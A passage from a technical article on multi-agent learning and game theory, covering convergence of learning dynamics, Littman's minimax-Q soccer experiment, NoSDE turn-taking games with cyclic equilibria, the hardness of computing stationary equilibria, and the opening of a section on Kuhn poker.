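Both methods assume a zero-sum game, or one with similar structure, and exact knowledge of the slopes. Under those assumptions their last iterate converges, unlike that of plain gradient learning, and in matrix games the exploitability falls by a constant factor per round. But that factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1. Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Cai and co-workers that optimistic mirror descent, a standard method of this kind, cannot guarantee even a 1/*T* rate that holds for all games.

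An optimistic learner remembers its last slope, which the rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem cannot do. Sarah Toonsi and Jeff Shamma studied *higher-order* learners, which have extra internal variables for storing forecasts or summaries of past payoffs but still know nothing of the other players' payoffs. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026), they proved that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes over all actions, some higher-order learners converge to that equilibrium, provided the game meets a technical condition that almost all games satisfy. The result covers Jordan's ring, so some uncoupled learners do converge to equilibrium in that game.

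The guarantee holds only if the players start near the equilibrium and someone chooses the learners to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma also constructed pairs of games in which any learners that are stable at one game's mixed equilibrium are unstable at the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell's conclusion that no rule works in every game therefore still holds when learners have memory. A learner whose payoffs have stopped changing should at least end up playing a best response to them, but some mixed equilibria are learnable only with unstable internal components, and learners with such components may not do so.

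### Seeing only what happens

In a real game of matching pennies, players see the opponent's coin but not the probability behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020) studied learners who have only this information, in two-action games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. They showed that the strategies of two learners cannot converge to the equilibrium if both learners' regret falls at the best possible rate and both respond in a regular way to the opponent's average past play. The result extends to optimistic learners, although these do converge when they can see the opponent's probabilities.

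Chance pushes the learner away from the equilibrium even when the opponent has already settled on a fair coin. After *n* tosses, heads will typically lead or trail tails by about √*n*. A multiplicative-weights learner with the step size that gives Hartline's bound responds to a lead of that size by playing one action about 70 per cent of the time, whatever *n* is. With a smaller response, the learner could ignore noise but would adapt too slowly to an opponent who really did favour heads.

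Under *bandit feedback*, a player observes only the payoff of the action it took. Fiegel and colleagues proved that the last iterate of uncoupled learners in this setting cannot approach equilibrium faster than 1/*T*^(1/4), while the average of their strategies can approach it at 1/√*T*. Ignoring constants, the average needs about 10,000 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.01, and the last iterate needs at least 100 million.

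The proof uses a variant of matching pennies with a small unknown number ε in its payoffs. The column player should mix half and half whatever ε is. The row player should play its first action 59 per cent of the time if ε is 0.05 and 43 per cent if ε is −0.05, so it must learn the sign. It can do so only while the column player deviates from the even mix, because against an even mix both rows have the same expected payoff whichever sign ε has. If the column player deviates by δ, a round provides evidence in proportion to (δε)². If the column player may keep deviating, about 1/ε² rounds are enough to learn the sign. If its play must also converge, δ has to shrink, so each round provides less evidence and learning the sign takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds.

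Several methods now reach this limit. Before 2025, the best high-probability guarantee was 1/*T*^(1/8). Fiegel and colleagues gave two methods that reach 1/*T*^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. One needs the players to share a random number so that they explore at the same time, and the other needs the number of rounds as an input. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) avoids both requirements with a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches the same rate in a wider class of two-player zero-sum games, where players can choose strategies from any convex set. All these results are for zero-sum games.

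Players who also see the opponent's actions can do better, as *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) notes in its survey of recent work. Fiegel and colleagues explain that such a player can estimate every entry of the payoff table, as long as both players keep trying all their actions, and then play the equilibrium of the estimated game. This restores the 1/√*T* rate, because the player no longer has to infer the payoffs from an opponent who is becoming harder to learn from.

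## Grid soccer: learners that can only pick one best action

The gradient learners in matching pennies could represent the equilibrium mix but did not stay at it. Other learning methods cannot represent a mix, because they end with one best action for each situation. The best known is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Michael Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a small soccer game to show how this limitation hurts a learner's play, and proposed a method that can represent a mix. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he recalls getting the idea from a video game called sumo, in which a good player has to behave randomly some of the time.

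### The game

The pitch is a grid of four rows and five columns with a goal at each end. Players A and B stand on different squares, and one of them has the ball. At each step, both choose at the same time to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the two moves are carried out in random order. If a move would take a player onto the other's square, it fails, and the player standing there gets the ball. A good defender therefore stands where the attacker wants to go. A player scores a point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and a random one of them gets the ball.

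Littman used a discount factor of 0.9, so a goal one step later is worth 90 per cent as much. This has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance that the game ends after each step.

In one position that Littman describes, a clever defender can forever block an attacker that always makes the same choice. If the attacker chooses at random between standing still and moving south, the defender must sometimes guess wrong.

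A simplified version shows how much the randomness is worth. Suppose that when both players make the same choice, the defender blocks the attacker and they face the same position again one step later. When they choose differently, the attacker gets an opening worth *w*. If the attacker tosses a fair coin, an opening appears with probability one half at each step, whatever the defender does. The value *V* of the position then satisfies *V* = ½*w* + ½(0.9*V*), so *V* is *w*/1.1, or about 91 per cent of *w*. If the defender can predict the attacker's choice, the position is worth nothing.

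### Why Q-learning picks one action

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one number for each state *s* and action *a*. This number, the *Q-value*, estimates the expected total discounted reward from taking that action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, it updates the entry:

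Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The term in square brackets is a new estimate of the Q-value, and the learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward it. In a fixed environment, the entries converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

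Always picking the action with the highest Q-value gives a deterministic policy, whatever values are in the table. By the indifference principle, the actions a player mixes at equilibrium have equal Q-values, so the table doesn't show how often to take each one. In the simplified soccer position, standing still and moving south are worth the same against a defender who guesses evenly. After finite training, one of the two entries will be slightly higher by chance, and the agent will choose that action every time.

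Always picking one best action does no harm to a single agent in a fixed environment, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. But in soccer, an opponent can learn which action the agent prefers. The Q-table also has no entry for the opponent's action, so each Q-value is an average over what the opponent did during training, and it goes out of date when the opponent changes.

### Minimax-Q

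Littman's method, *minimax-Q*, has a separate entry Q(*s*, *a*, *o*) for each action *o* that the opponent might take at the same time. The learner must therefore be able to see the opponent's moves. In each state, these entries form a payoff table like the one for the penalty kick, and the learner looks for the mix π with the best guaranteed payoff:

*V*(*s*) = max over π of min over *o* of Σ π(*a*) Q(*s*, *a*, *o*)

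The sum runs over the learner's own actions. The minimum only needs to cover the opponent's pure choices, since mixing them can't push the payoff below the lowest pure-choice payoff. Finding π is a linear program, which maximises one quantity subject to linear inequalities.

In rock-paper-scissors, let *v* be the payoff that the mix guarantees, and write *rock*, *paper* and *scissors* for the three probabilities. The constraints are

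against rock: *paper* − *scissors* ≥ *v*
against paper: *scissors* − *rock* ≥ *v*
against scissors: *rock* − *paper* ≥ *v*

and the probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3*v*, so no mix guarantees more than zero. To guarantee exactly zero, *paper* must be at least *scissors*, *scissors* at least *rock*, and *rock* at least *paper*. All three probabilities must then be equal, at one third each.

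The update rule has the same form as before, with *V*(*s′*) in place of the maximum:

Q(*s*, *a*, *o*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*, *o*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)]

After each update, the learner re-solves the linear program for state *s* and stores the new mix and value. The stored mixes make up a stochastic policy.

Lloyd Shapley had proved in 1953 that a related procedure, which recomputes the value of every state from the values of its successors, finds the equilibrium values of any two-player zero-sum game of this kind. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) explains why. If every entry of a payoff table changes by at most δ, the table's value also changes by at most δ. Future values enter the table multiplied by the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9 the largest error shrinks by at least 10 per cent in each pass over the states, and less than 1 per cent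 of it is left after 44 passes.

In 1994 Littman could not prove that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later did. Their proof assumes that the players keep trying every combination of actions in every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the learned policy plays the equilibrium even against opponents whose mistakes it could exploit.

### The experiment

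Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each method, one learner trained against a player who moved at random, and the other against a second learner using the same method. During training, every learner took a random action 20 per cent of the time.

He then froze the policies and tested them against three kinds of opponent: the random player, a hand-written deterministic player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger, which was a new Q-learner trained to beat the frozen policy. Q-learning works here because a frozen opponent is a fixed environment, in which some deterministic policy is a best response.

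Each test lasted 100,000 steps, and each step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate the discount factor. The table shows the percentage of decided games that each policy won, with the number of decided games in brackets.

| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained on random player | Minimax-Q, trained on twin | Q-learning, trained on random player | Q-learning, trained on twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
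| Random player | 99.3 (6,500) | 99.3 (7,200) | 99.4 (11,300) | 99.5 (8,600) |
| Hand-built player | 48.1 (4,300) | 53.7 (5,300) | 26.1 (14,300) | 76.3 (3,300) |
| Own challenger | 35.0 (4,300) | 37.5 (4,400) | 0.0 (5,500) | 0.0 (1,200) |

Against the random player, the four policies look equally good. If anything, Q-learning looks better, because the policy it trained against that player scored far more often than either minimax-Q policy. Against the hand-built player, the Q-learned policy trained against its twin did better than the one trained against the random player, but Littman put this down to luck. The twin-trained policy had happened to learn a perfect defence against the hand-built player, and the result might have been reversed against a slightly different opponent.

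Neither Q-learned policy won any decided game against its challenger. Every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, and the challengers found it. The twin-trained policy had the best results in the first two tests, so on those tests alone it would have looked the strongest of the four.

The minimax-Q policies were not at equilibrium either. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy should win at least as often as it loses against any challenger. Littman described the better of the two as "beatable but only barely so", but its challenger won five games for every three it lost. He concluded that a million steps had not been enough for the method to converge.

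The percentages also don't show the margin by which each policy lost. Over 100,000 steps, the challengers outscored the two minimax-Q policies by about 1,290 and 1,100 goals, the Q-learned policy trained on the random player by 5,500, and the twin-trained one by 1,200. Exploitability depends on this margin, and by that measure the twin-trained Q-learner did about as well as minimax-Q, because it seldom conceded even though it could not score against its challenger. The experiment clearly shows that a deterministic attack fails against a prepared defender, but it gives weaker evidence that minimax-Q, after this much training, was less exploitable overall.

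### Testing a policy with a trained challenger

Researchers still use Littman's third test. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used search and reinforcement learning together to train challengers for games so large that nobody can compute an exact best response.

They also showed on small games that ordinary matches can understate how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, they trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and matched it against a player close to equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 points per game, but an exact best response would have won 2.39 points per game from it, averaged over the two seats. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who chose every action at random.

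A trained challenger gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better one might win more. In Leduc poker, the learned challengers won 93 per cent as much from the A2C agent as exact best responses would. In a large game nobody can compute the exact figure, so a policy that does well against its challengers may still have a weakness they missed.

Even very strong programs have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It won more than 97 per cent of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well itself. Human experts learned to do the same, and the weakness persisted after further training meant to remove it. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents had given no sign of the weakness. A deterministic policy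 was not the cause, since Go needs no randomness.

### When the allowed policies contain no equilibrium

Two Q-learners playing each other may also have no equilibrium to find. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) studies games in which each player can use only some policies. It defines a *restricted equilibrium* as a set of allowed policies, one per player, where no player gains by switching to another allowed policy.

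Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if both players must use pure strategies. Learners that always seek their best response can settle only at an equilibrium, so two Q-learners cannot settle in such a game.

Nash's proof fails here because it requires a convex set of strategies, and the pure strategies are separate points. Some other restrictions leave the set convex, and Bowling and Veloso proved that in a game with a single state, this is enough to guarantee a restricted equilibrium. In one of their examples, the column player must play paper exactly half the time but may divide the rest freely between rock and scissors. The allowed strategies form a line segment, which is convex. In the restricted equilibrium, the column player chooses rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth, while the row player chooses paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. The column player loses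 an average of a sixth of a point per round because of the restriction.

In games with several states, a convex set of policies does not guarantee an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso's counterexample is a zero-sum game in which the column player first chooses left or right, which almost always leads to the matching one of two other states. The players choose again there, then return to the start. Each player must use the same probabilities in every state, as an agent would if it could not tell the states apart.

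If the row player mixes evenly, always choosing left and always choosing right are both best responses for the column player. A mixture of the two is not, because a column player who mixes often goes to one state and then takes the action that suits the other. The set of best responses is therefore not convex, and Kakutani's theorem, which Nash used in his 1950 proof, does not apply. If the row player favours one action, the column player has only one best response, which is deterministic. No pair of deterministic strategies is stable, so the game has no restricted equilibrium.

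Bowling and Veloso proved that an equilibrium exists, with discounted rewards, if each player can choose its action probabilities independently in each state, from a convex set. A table of probabilities meets this condition, but a neural network generally does not, because it uses the same parameters in many states. A stochastic policy therefore avoids Q-learning's difficulty in rock-paper-scissors, but Nash's guarantee that an equilibrium exists still does not extend to every learner.

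### Value-based methods since 1994

In his retrospective, Littman describes the 1994 experiments as small and the paper as a product of its time. He learned only afterwards that game theorists had long studied what he called Markov games under the name stochastic games.

Some critics asked why Littman had frozen the policies before testing them. An agent that keeps learning may not need a stochastic policy, since it can change its behaviour when an opponent starts to exploit it. Littman replied that it is reasonable to want training to produce a good policy that needs no further learning. In 1994 he had also warned that an opponent could deliberately teach a learning agent a bad habit and then exploit it.

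He also accepted the criticism that what minimax-Q learns depends on its training opponent. An uncooperative opponent can keep play within a small part of the game, leaving the learner unprepared for the rest. He preferred the guarantees of R-Max, a later method that builds a model of the game. R-Max assumes the highest possible reward in states it has seldom visited, which draws the learner toward them.

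Littman was also concerned about solving a linear program at every step, and suggested that approximate or iterative solutions might be enough. In *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025) kept the linear program but replaced the table with a neural network that outputs a Q-value for each pair of actions. Their method enlarges each update by a factor *w* to speed up learning. They tested it on versions of Littman's soccer game. In the version with 121 states, the final training error fell from 0.177 to 0.021 with *w* = 1.2 but rose to 0.356 with *w* = 2. This error measures how well the network's values agree with its own targets, and the policies were not tested against trained challengers, so the results do not show whether they became harder to exploit.

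*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) uses an iterative method instead. It searches several moves ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess, but treats each position as a small simultaneous game. It solves these games by *regret matching*, which plays a game repeatedly and chooses each action in proportion to how much better that action would have done so far than the actions actually played. The average strategy over these rounds is the solution. A neural network estimates the values of positions at the edge of the search.

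Becker and Sunberg tested the program on a pursuit game in which a defender tries to intercept an attacker before it reaches a goal area. With 50 searches per move, the program gained an average of 0.60 points per game over the same search without the network. They also let each search start from regrets a network had already learned. In a small test with perfectly accurate regrets, this reduced the distance from equilibrium by 40 per cent, but when the errors reached 0.2 it did more harm than good. The main comparisons pit one search program against another and, like Littman's first two tests, do not measure exploitability.

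Players can also learn without solving any game. In the method that Ozdaglar and colleagues describe, each player estimates the opponent's mix in each state from past play and takes a best response to it, as in fictitious play. Each player also updates its Q-values, but so much more slowly that each state is nearly a fixed game while the estimates adjust. In two-player zero-sum games, the estimated mixes converge to an equilibrium if play keeps returning to every state. A player always takes a single best action, so its mix appears only in how often it has taken each one. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, use smoothed best responses and prove convergence to approximate equilibria for players who see only their own payoffs, both in zero-sum games and in teams with a shared reward.

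Errors in Q-values affect every method that computes a policy from them. A tiny error can make the linear program switch from one mix to a very different one. In a zero-sum game this lowers the guaranteed payoff only slightly. If no entry in a state's table is wrong by more than δ, the resulting mix guarantees a payoff within 2δ of the most that any mix could guarantee under the correct table.

When the players' interests are only partly opposed, a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a small error in the learner's estimates can change which one it selects. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Nash equilibrium in each state with a smoothed one, in which players are averse to risk and favour better actions without always choosing the best. This equilibrium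 changes only gradually as the estimates change. In the paper's experiments, the resulting policies did much better than Nash-based ones when paired with partners they had not trained with. Other researchers avoid the problem by training a stochastic policy directly, with a penalty for being too deterministic. Littman doubts that games with partly opposed interests can be "meaningfully solved", and in some of them even exact equilibrium Q-values do not determine the policy.

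## A turn-taking game that needs randomness although nothing is hidden

Players who take turns and see everything may still need to randomise if their interests are only partly opposed. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) constructed an example with two states and two actions in each. Q-learning fails in soccer because it always outputs one best action, but this game poses another difficulty, because a learner could have every exact equilibrium Q-value and be able to randomise, yet still lack the information to choose its probabilities.

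### Keep or send

Player 1 alone moves in state 1 and Player 2 alone moves in state 2. The player to move either keeps the game in the current state or sends it to the other one.

| State | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Player 1 moves) | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (Player 1 moves) | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (Player 2 moves) | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (Player 2 moves) | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

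The discount factor is 3/4, so earning 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4.

A policy is *stationary* if it uses the same action probabilities every time the game is in a given state. There are four pairs of deterministic stationary policies, and in each of them one player wants to change. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 does best to always send too, which earns 3 on each return to state 1 and is worth about 5.14, against 4 for always keeping. But then Player 1 earns nothing by sending and 4 by keeping, so Player 1 keeps. Player 2 then does better to keep as well, because the game would stay in state 1 after a send, and Player 2 earns nothing there. Once Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 does better to send again, because earning 3 per step in state 2 is worth 9 from state 1, against 4 for keeping.

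Zinkevich and colleagues call such games *NoSDE* games, pronounced "nasty", for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They proved that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which, by definition, at least one player must randomise.

### Solving for the equilibrium

As in the penalty kick, both players must mix. Let *q* be the probability that Player 2 sends in state 2. Player 1 mixes only if keeping and sending are worth the same.

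Keeping forever is worth 4, so state 1 is worth 4 to Player 1. Sending gives no immediate reward and leads to state 2, so it is worth ¾ of Player 1's value in state 2. For this to equal 4, state 2 must be worth 16/3 to Player 1.

That value depends on what Player 2 does there. If Player 2 sends, Player 1 gets 0 + ¾ × 4 = 3. If Player 2 keeps, Player 1 gets 3 + ¾ × 16/3 = 7. Hence

3*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 16/3

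and *q* = 5/12.

The calculation for Player 2 is similar. State 2 is worth 4 to Player 2 if they keep, so sending is equally good only if state 1 is worth 16/3. In state 1, Player 2 gets 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 if Player 1 sends and 0 + ¾ × 16/3 = 4 if Player 1 keeps. If *p* is the probability that Player 1 sends, then 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 16/3, so *p* = 2/3.

### What the randomness is for

In the penalty kick, a goalkeeper who learned the kicker's choice a moment early would gain from it. In this game, each player sees every move before replying, and randomness serves to set the value of future play rather than to hide a choice. Player 2 sends 5/12 of the time, which gives state 2 exactly the value that makes Player 1 indifferent between going there and staying in state 1.

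Turn-taking zero-sum games with nothing hidden don't need randomness, because when two actions are worth the same to the player moving, they are also worth the same to the opponent, so it doesn't matter which one the mover picks. In state 2 of this game, both actions are worth 4 to Player 2, but they are worth 7 and 3 to Player 1, so Player 1's best action depends on how Player 2 chooses between them. Garrido-Merchán (2026) remarks in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that taking turns "removes the need for mixing". That is true of the games he is discussing there, in which one side tries to satisfy a condition and the other tries to prevent it, but not of turn-taking games in general.

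The equilibrium is also a poor outcome for both players. Starting in state 1, it is worth 4 to Player 1 and 16/3 to Player 2, whereas they would get 9 and 6 if Player 1 sent and Player 2 then kept for ever. But Player 2 cannot be relied on to keep, because if Player 1 is sure to send, Player 2 profits by sending the game back and collecting 3 again.

### One Q-table, many equilibria

The main theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues is that for every NoSDE game there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, a set of slides by Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), shows how to construct such games. Player 1 gets an extra reward *x* for sending and another *x* whenever Player 2 keeps, while everything else stays the same.

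Player 1 now receives *x* immediately for sending, so for Player 1 to remain indifferent, the value of state 2 must fall to 16/3 − 4*x*/3. When Player 2 keeps, Player 1 gains *x* immediately but loses ¾ × 4*x*/3 = *x* from the lower value of staying in state 2, so Player 1's Q-value is still 7. To lower the value of state 2 to the required level, Player 2 must send with probability (5 + 4*x*)/12. With *x* = 1, the two games compare as follows.

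| | Original game | Game with *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's Q-values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1's Q-values in state 2 (keep, send) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Player 2's Q-values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2's Q-values in state 2 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1's value of state 2 | 16/3 | 4 |
| Probability that Player 2 sends | 5/12 | 3/4 |

A method that computes its policy from the Q-values alone must give the same answer in both games, so it is wrong in at least one. Using 5/12 in the second game would make Player 1 strictly prefer to send every time, and the cycle of best replies would start again. More training data doesn't help, because the Q-values are already exact. There are infinitely many such games, one for each value of *x* in a range.

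A learner can recover the mix if it also stores the value of each state, as the bottom half of the table suggests, because 16/3 lies 5/12 of the way from 7 down to 3, and 4 lies 3/4 of the way. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that storing both kinds of value might avoid the problem, but they knew of no algorithm that did so and left the idea for others.

Twenty years later, *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) proved that this information is enough for two-player turn-taking games in general. Given the rules of the game and each player's value in every state at some stationary equilibrium, linear programming quickly finds probabilities that produce those values and use only best actions. Finding the values is the difficult part. When actions tie for the player to move, the other player's value can lie anywhere between the results of those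 actions, here between 3 and 7, and the right value depends on the values in other states.

### Rotating through fixed policies

*Value iteration*, the planning method behind Q-learning, starts from a guess at the value of every state. It computes Q-values from the guess, picks a policy that is an equilibrium when those Q-values are treated as payoffs, computes new state values from that policy, and repeats. In a turn-taking game, this policy usually has the player to move take the action with the highest Q-value. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in NoSDE games this process never converges to the values of the stationary equilibrium. With a standard rule for choosing among equilibria, it ends in a repeating cycle of policies.

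They called the result a *cyclic equilibrium*. The players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies, one per step, and neither can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. Unlike tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, the schedule does not depend on earlier moves.

In the keep-or-send game, value iteration started from zero settles into a cycle of five policies. Each round adds one step to the beginning of the game, so the players use the policies in the reverse of the order in which they were computed.

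| Step of the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | send |
| 4 | send | send |
| 5 | send | keep |

From any starting point, play soon settles into a five-step cycle. Player 1 sends at step 4, and Player 2 keeps for three steps and sends the game back at step 3 of the next cycle. In each cycle Player 1 earns 9 and Player 2 earns 6, an average of 1.8 and 1.2 per step. The randomised equilibrium gives them long-run averages of about 1.21 and 1.13.

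Zinkevich and colleagues tested how often value iteration finds such cycles. They generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions, with random rewards between 0 and 99 and a discount factor of 3/4. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of the games, counting a stationary equilibrium as a cycle of length one. Among the games where it failed to find a stationary equilibrium, 52 per cent had a deterministic one that it missed. The other 48 per cent had no deterministic equilibrium, and these made up as much as 5 per cent of all the games generated.

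They also tested games in which both players move at once. One selection rule, which picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, led to a cyclic equilibrium about 99 per cent of the time. But in 26 per cent of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight versions of value iteration they compared found a stationary equilibrium. Games with random rewards and transitions may not resemble the games people care about, but Greenwald and colleagues list two less artificial cases where value iteration reached a cycle: a small grid game from earlier research and a market with automated sellers and buyers.

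### A clock or a coin

Players have a reason to follow the rotating schedule, because at every step of the five-step cycle the player to move loses by departing from it, though at one step the loss is only 1/16 of a point. In the mixed equilibrium, Player 2 has no such reason to keep to a frequency of 5/12. Being predictable also does the players no harm here, unlike in matching pennies, where a schedule that fixed each player's coin in advance would not be an equilibrium.

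The drawback is that both players need synchronized clocks. If Player 2's clock runs one step ahead, the long-run averages fall from 1.8 and 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.0. If it runs one step behind, the players can end up in a pattern that gives each of them only 0.6. A stationary policy needs no clock and no agreement about where the cycle starts, so a player can join at any time.

Randomness is thus necessary in this game only if policies must be stationary. If policies can depend on the time step, players can use *backward induction*, treating the game as if it ended at a step so distant that discounting makes everything after it negligible, and working back from there. In a turn-taking game this gives one best action at each step, apart from ties, and so a deterministic approximate equilibrium of any required accuracy. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium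 in Stochastic Games*, cut off the game after ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, where ε is the error allowed and γ the discount factor. With a discount factor of 3/4 and an error of one thousandth, that is 28 steps.

*Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) describes a three-player game that has only cyclic equilibria, without even an approximate stationary one. Such a game cannot have discounting, because discounting guarantees a stationary equilibrium. In 2005, Greenwald and colleagues left open whether every turn-taking game has a deterministic cyclic equilibrium, and whether value iteration always ends in a cycle.

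### Learners that find the random equilibrium

*Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2019) tested whether learners could reach the stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game on their own. It placed a separate no-regret learner in each state and gave it the current Q-values as payoffs. With all six kinds of learner tested, the average Q-values approached the equilibrium Q-values, but the average policies settled at different frequencies. Only two kinds reached the equilibrium frequency, with Player 1 sending two thirds of the time. This fits the theorem, since correct Q-values are compatible with many policies.

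The two successful learners were optimistic multiplicative weights and a new variant of regret matching called RM++, which counts an action's regret in a round only when it is positive. Both also converged in their last iterate, while the current policies of the other four kept cycling. Optimistic multiplicative weights did not converge in its standard form, which counts the latest payoffs twice, but it did when it counted them four times or more.

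The theorem does not apply to these learners because their policies depend on a running total of past payoffs or regrets, which contains information that the final Q-values lack. But the evidence for convergence is experimental. Kash and colleagues proved convergence only for single-agent problems and closely related ones, and in their experiments on games each learner could see the other's current policy.

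### How hard stationary equilibria are to compute

The keep-or-send game can be solved with a few lines of algebra, but larger games of the same kind are hard to solve. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. The problem is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, and Hansen and Nie showed that it is no harder, at least for two players who take turns. They also gave a simpler proof of hardness, which covers any error below about 0.0006 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

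Their proof relies on the same effect as the keep-or-send game, in which how one player will randomise later determines which action the other prefers now. It turns a circuit into a game with one state for each wire, and the probability of choosing action 1 in that state represents the wire's signal. For a NOT gate, Player 1 chooses in the output state between a fixed payment (action 1) and moving to the input state, where Player 1 is paid if Player 2 chooses action 1. Player 1 prefers to move if Player 2 usually chooses action 1, which makes the output signal low, and prefers the fixed payment if Player 2 seldom does, which makes it high. Other gates work similarly, and any stationary equilibrium of the whole game gives a consistent set of signals for the circuit. Finding such signals is PPAD-complete.

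Hansen and Nie constructed games in which three players stand in a ring and each can pass the move on or end the game. Some of these games have only one stationary equilibrium, and its probabilities are irrational.

Allowing the players to correlate their actions does not remove the difficulty. In a game with one state, linear programming quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. But in a turn-taking game only one player acts at a time, so there is nothing to correlate, and stationary coarse correlated equilibria, in which play depends only on the current state, are as hard to find as stationary Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that the hardness does not depend on control passing back and forth, because it remains when one player controls every transition and both affect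 the rewards. In those games, however, no-regret learning efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not stationary if the players may share a random draw at the start, use it to choose one deterministic stationary policy each, and keep to those policies throughout.

The problem is much easier when strategies can change over time, because backward induction then finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed that players who don't know the rules at the start can learn such an equilibrium efficiently if they share a source of random numbers. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) also lets strategies depend on past play. It finds the best correlated equilibrium by keeping a set of possible values for each state instead of a single value. The best stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard to compute.

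In his survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán lists the insufficiency of Q-values among the "correspondences that fail". He also points out that when players' interests are only partly opposed, errors in value iteration need not shrink each round as they do in zero-sum games, even if the players have a rule for choosing among a state's equilibria. He concludes that dynamic programming, which includes value iteration and backward induction, has no general counterpart for these games. This is too strong if policies may change over time, because backward induction then works. For stationary policies his conclusion is consistent with the hardness results, although a fast method may still exist for particular classes of games.

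## Poker: bluffing frequencies and learning by averaging

Poker players take turns, as in the keep-or-send game, but each also holds cards that the others cannot see. The bets are public, so a player who always plays the same hand in the same way reveals it. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that if a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold every time, and the best hand will win almost nothing. To win money with strong hands, a player must sometimes *bluff*, which means betting with a weak one. But if a player bluffs too often, opponents will always call.

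### Kuhn's three-card game

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn worked out how often to bluff in a poker game small enough to solve on paper. Researchers still test new methods on the game, and some now train language models on it.

The pack contains only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip, the *ante*, into the pot and draw a card. Player 1 either bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, Player 2 either calls by adding a chip or folds and gives up the pot. After a pass, Player 2 either passes too or bets, and Player 1 must call or fold in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Each player wins or loses two chips if somebody calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

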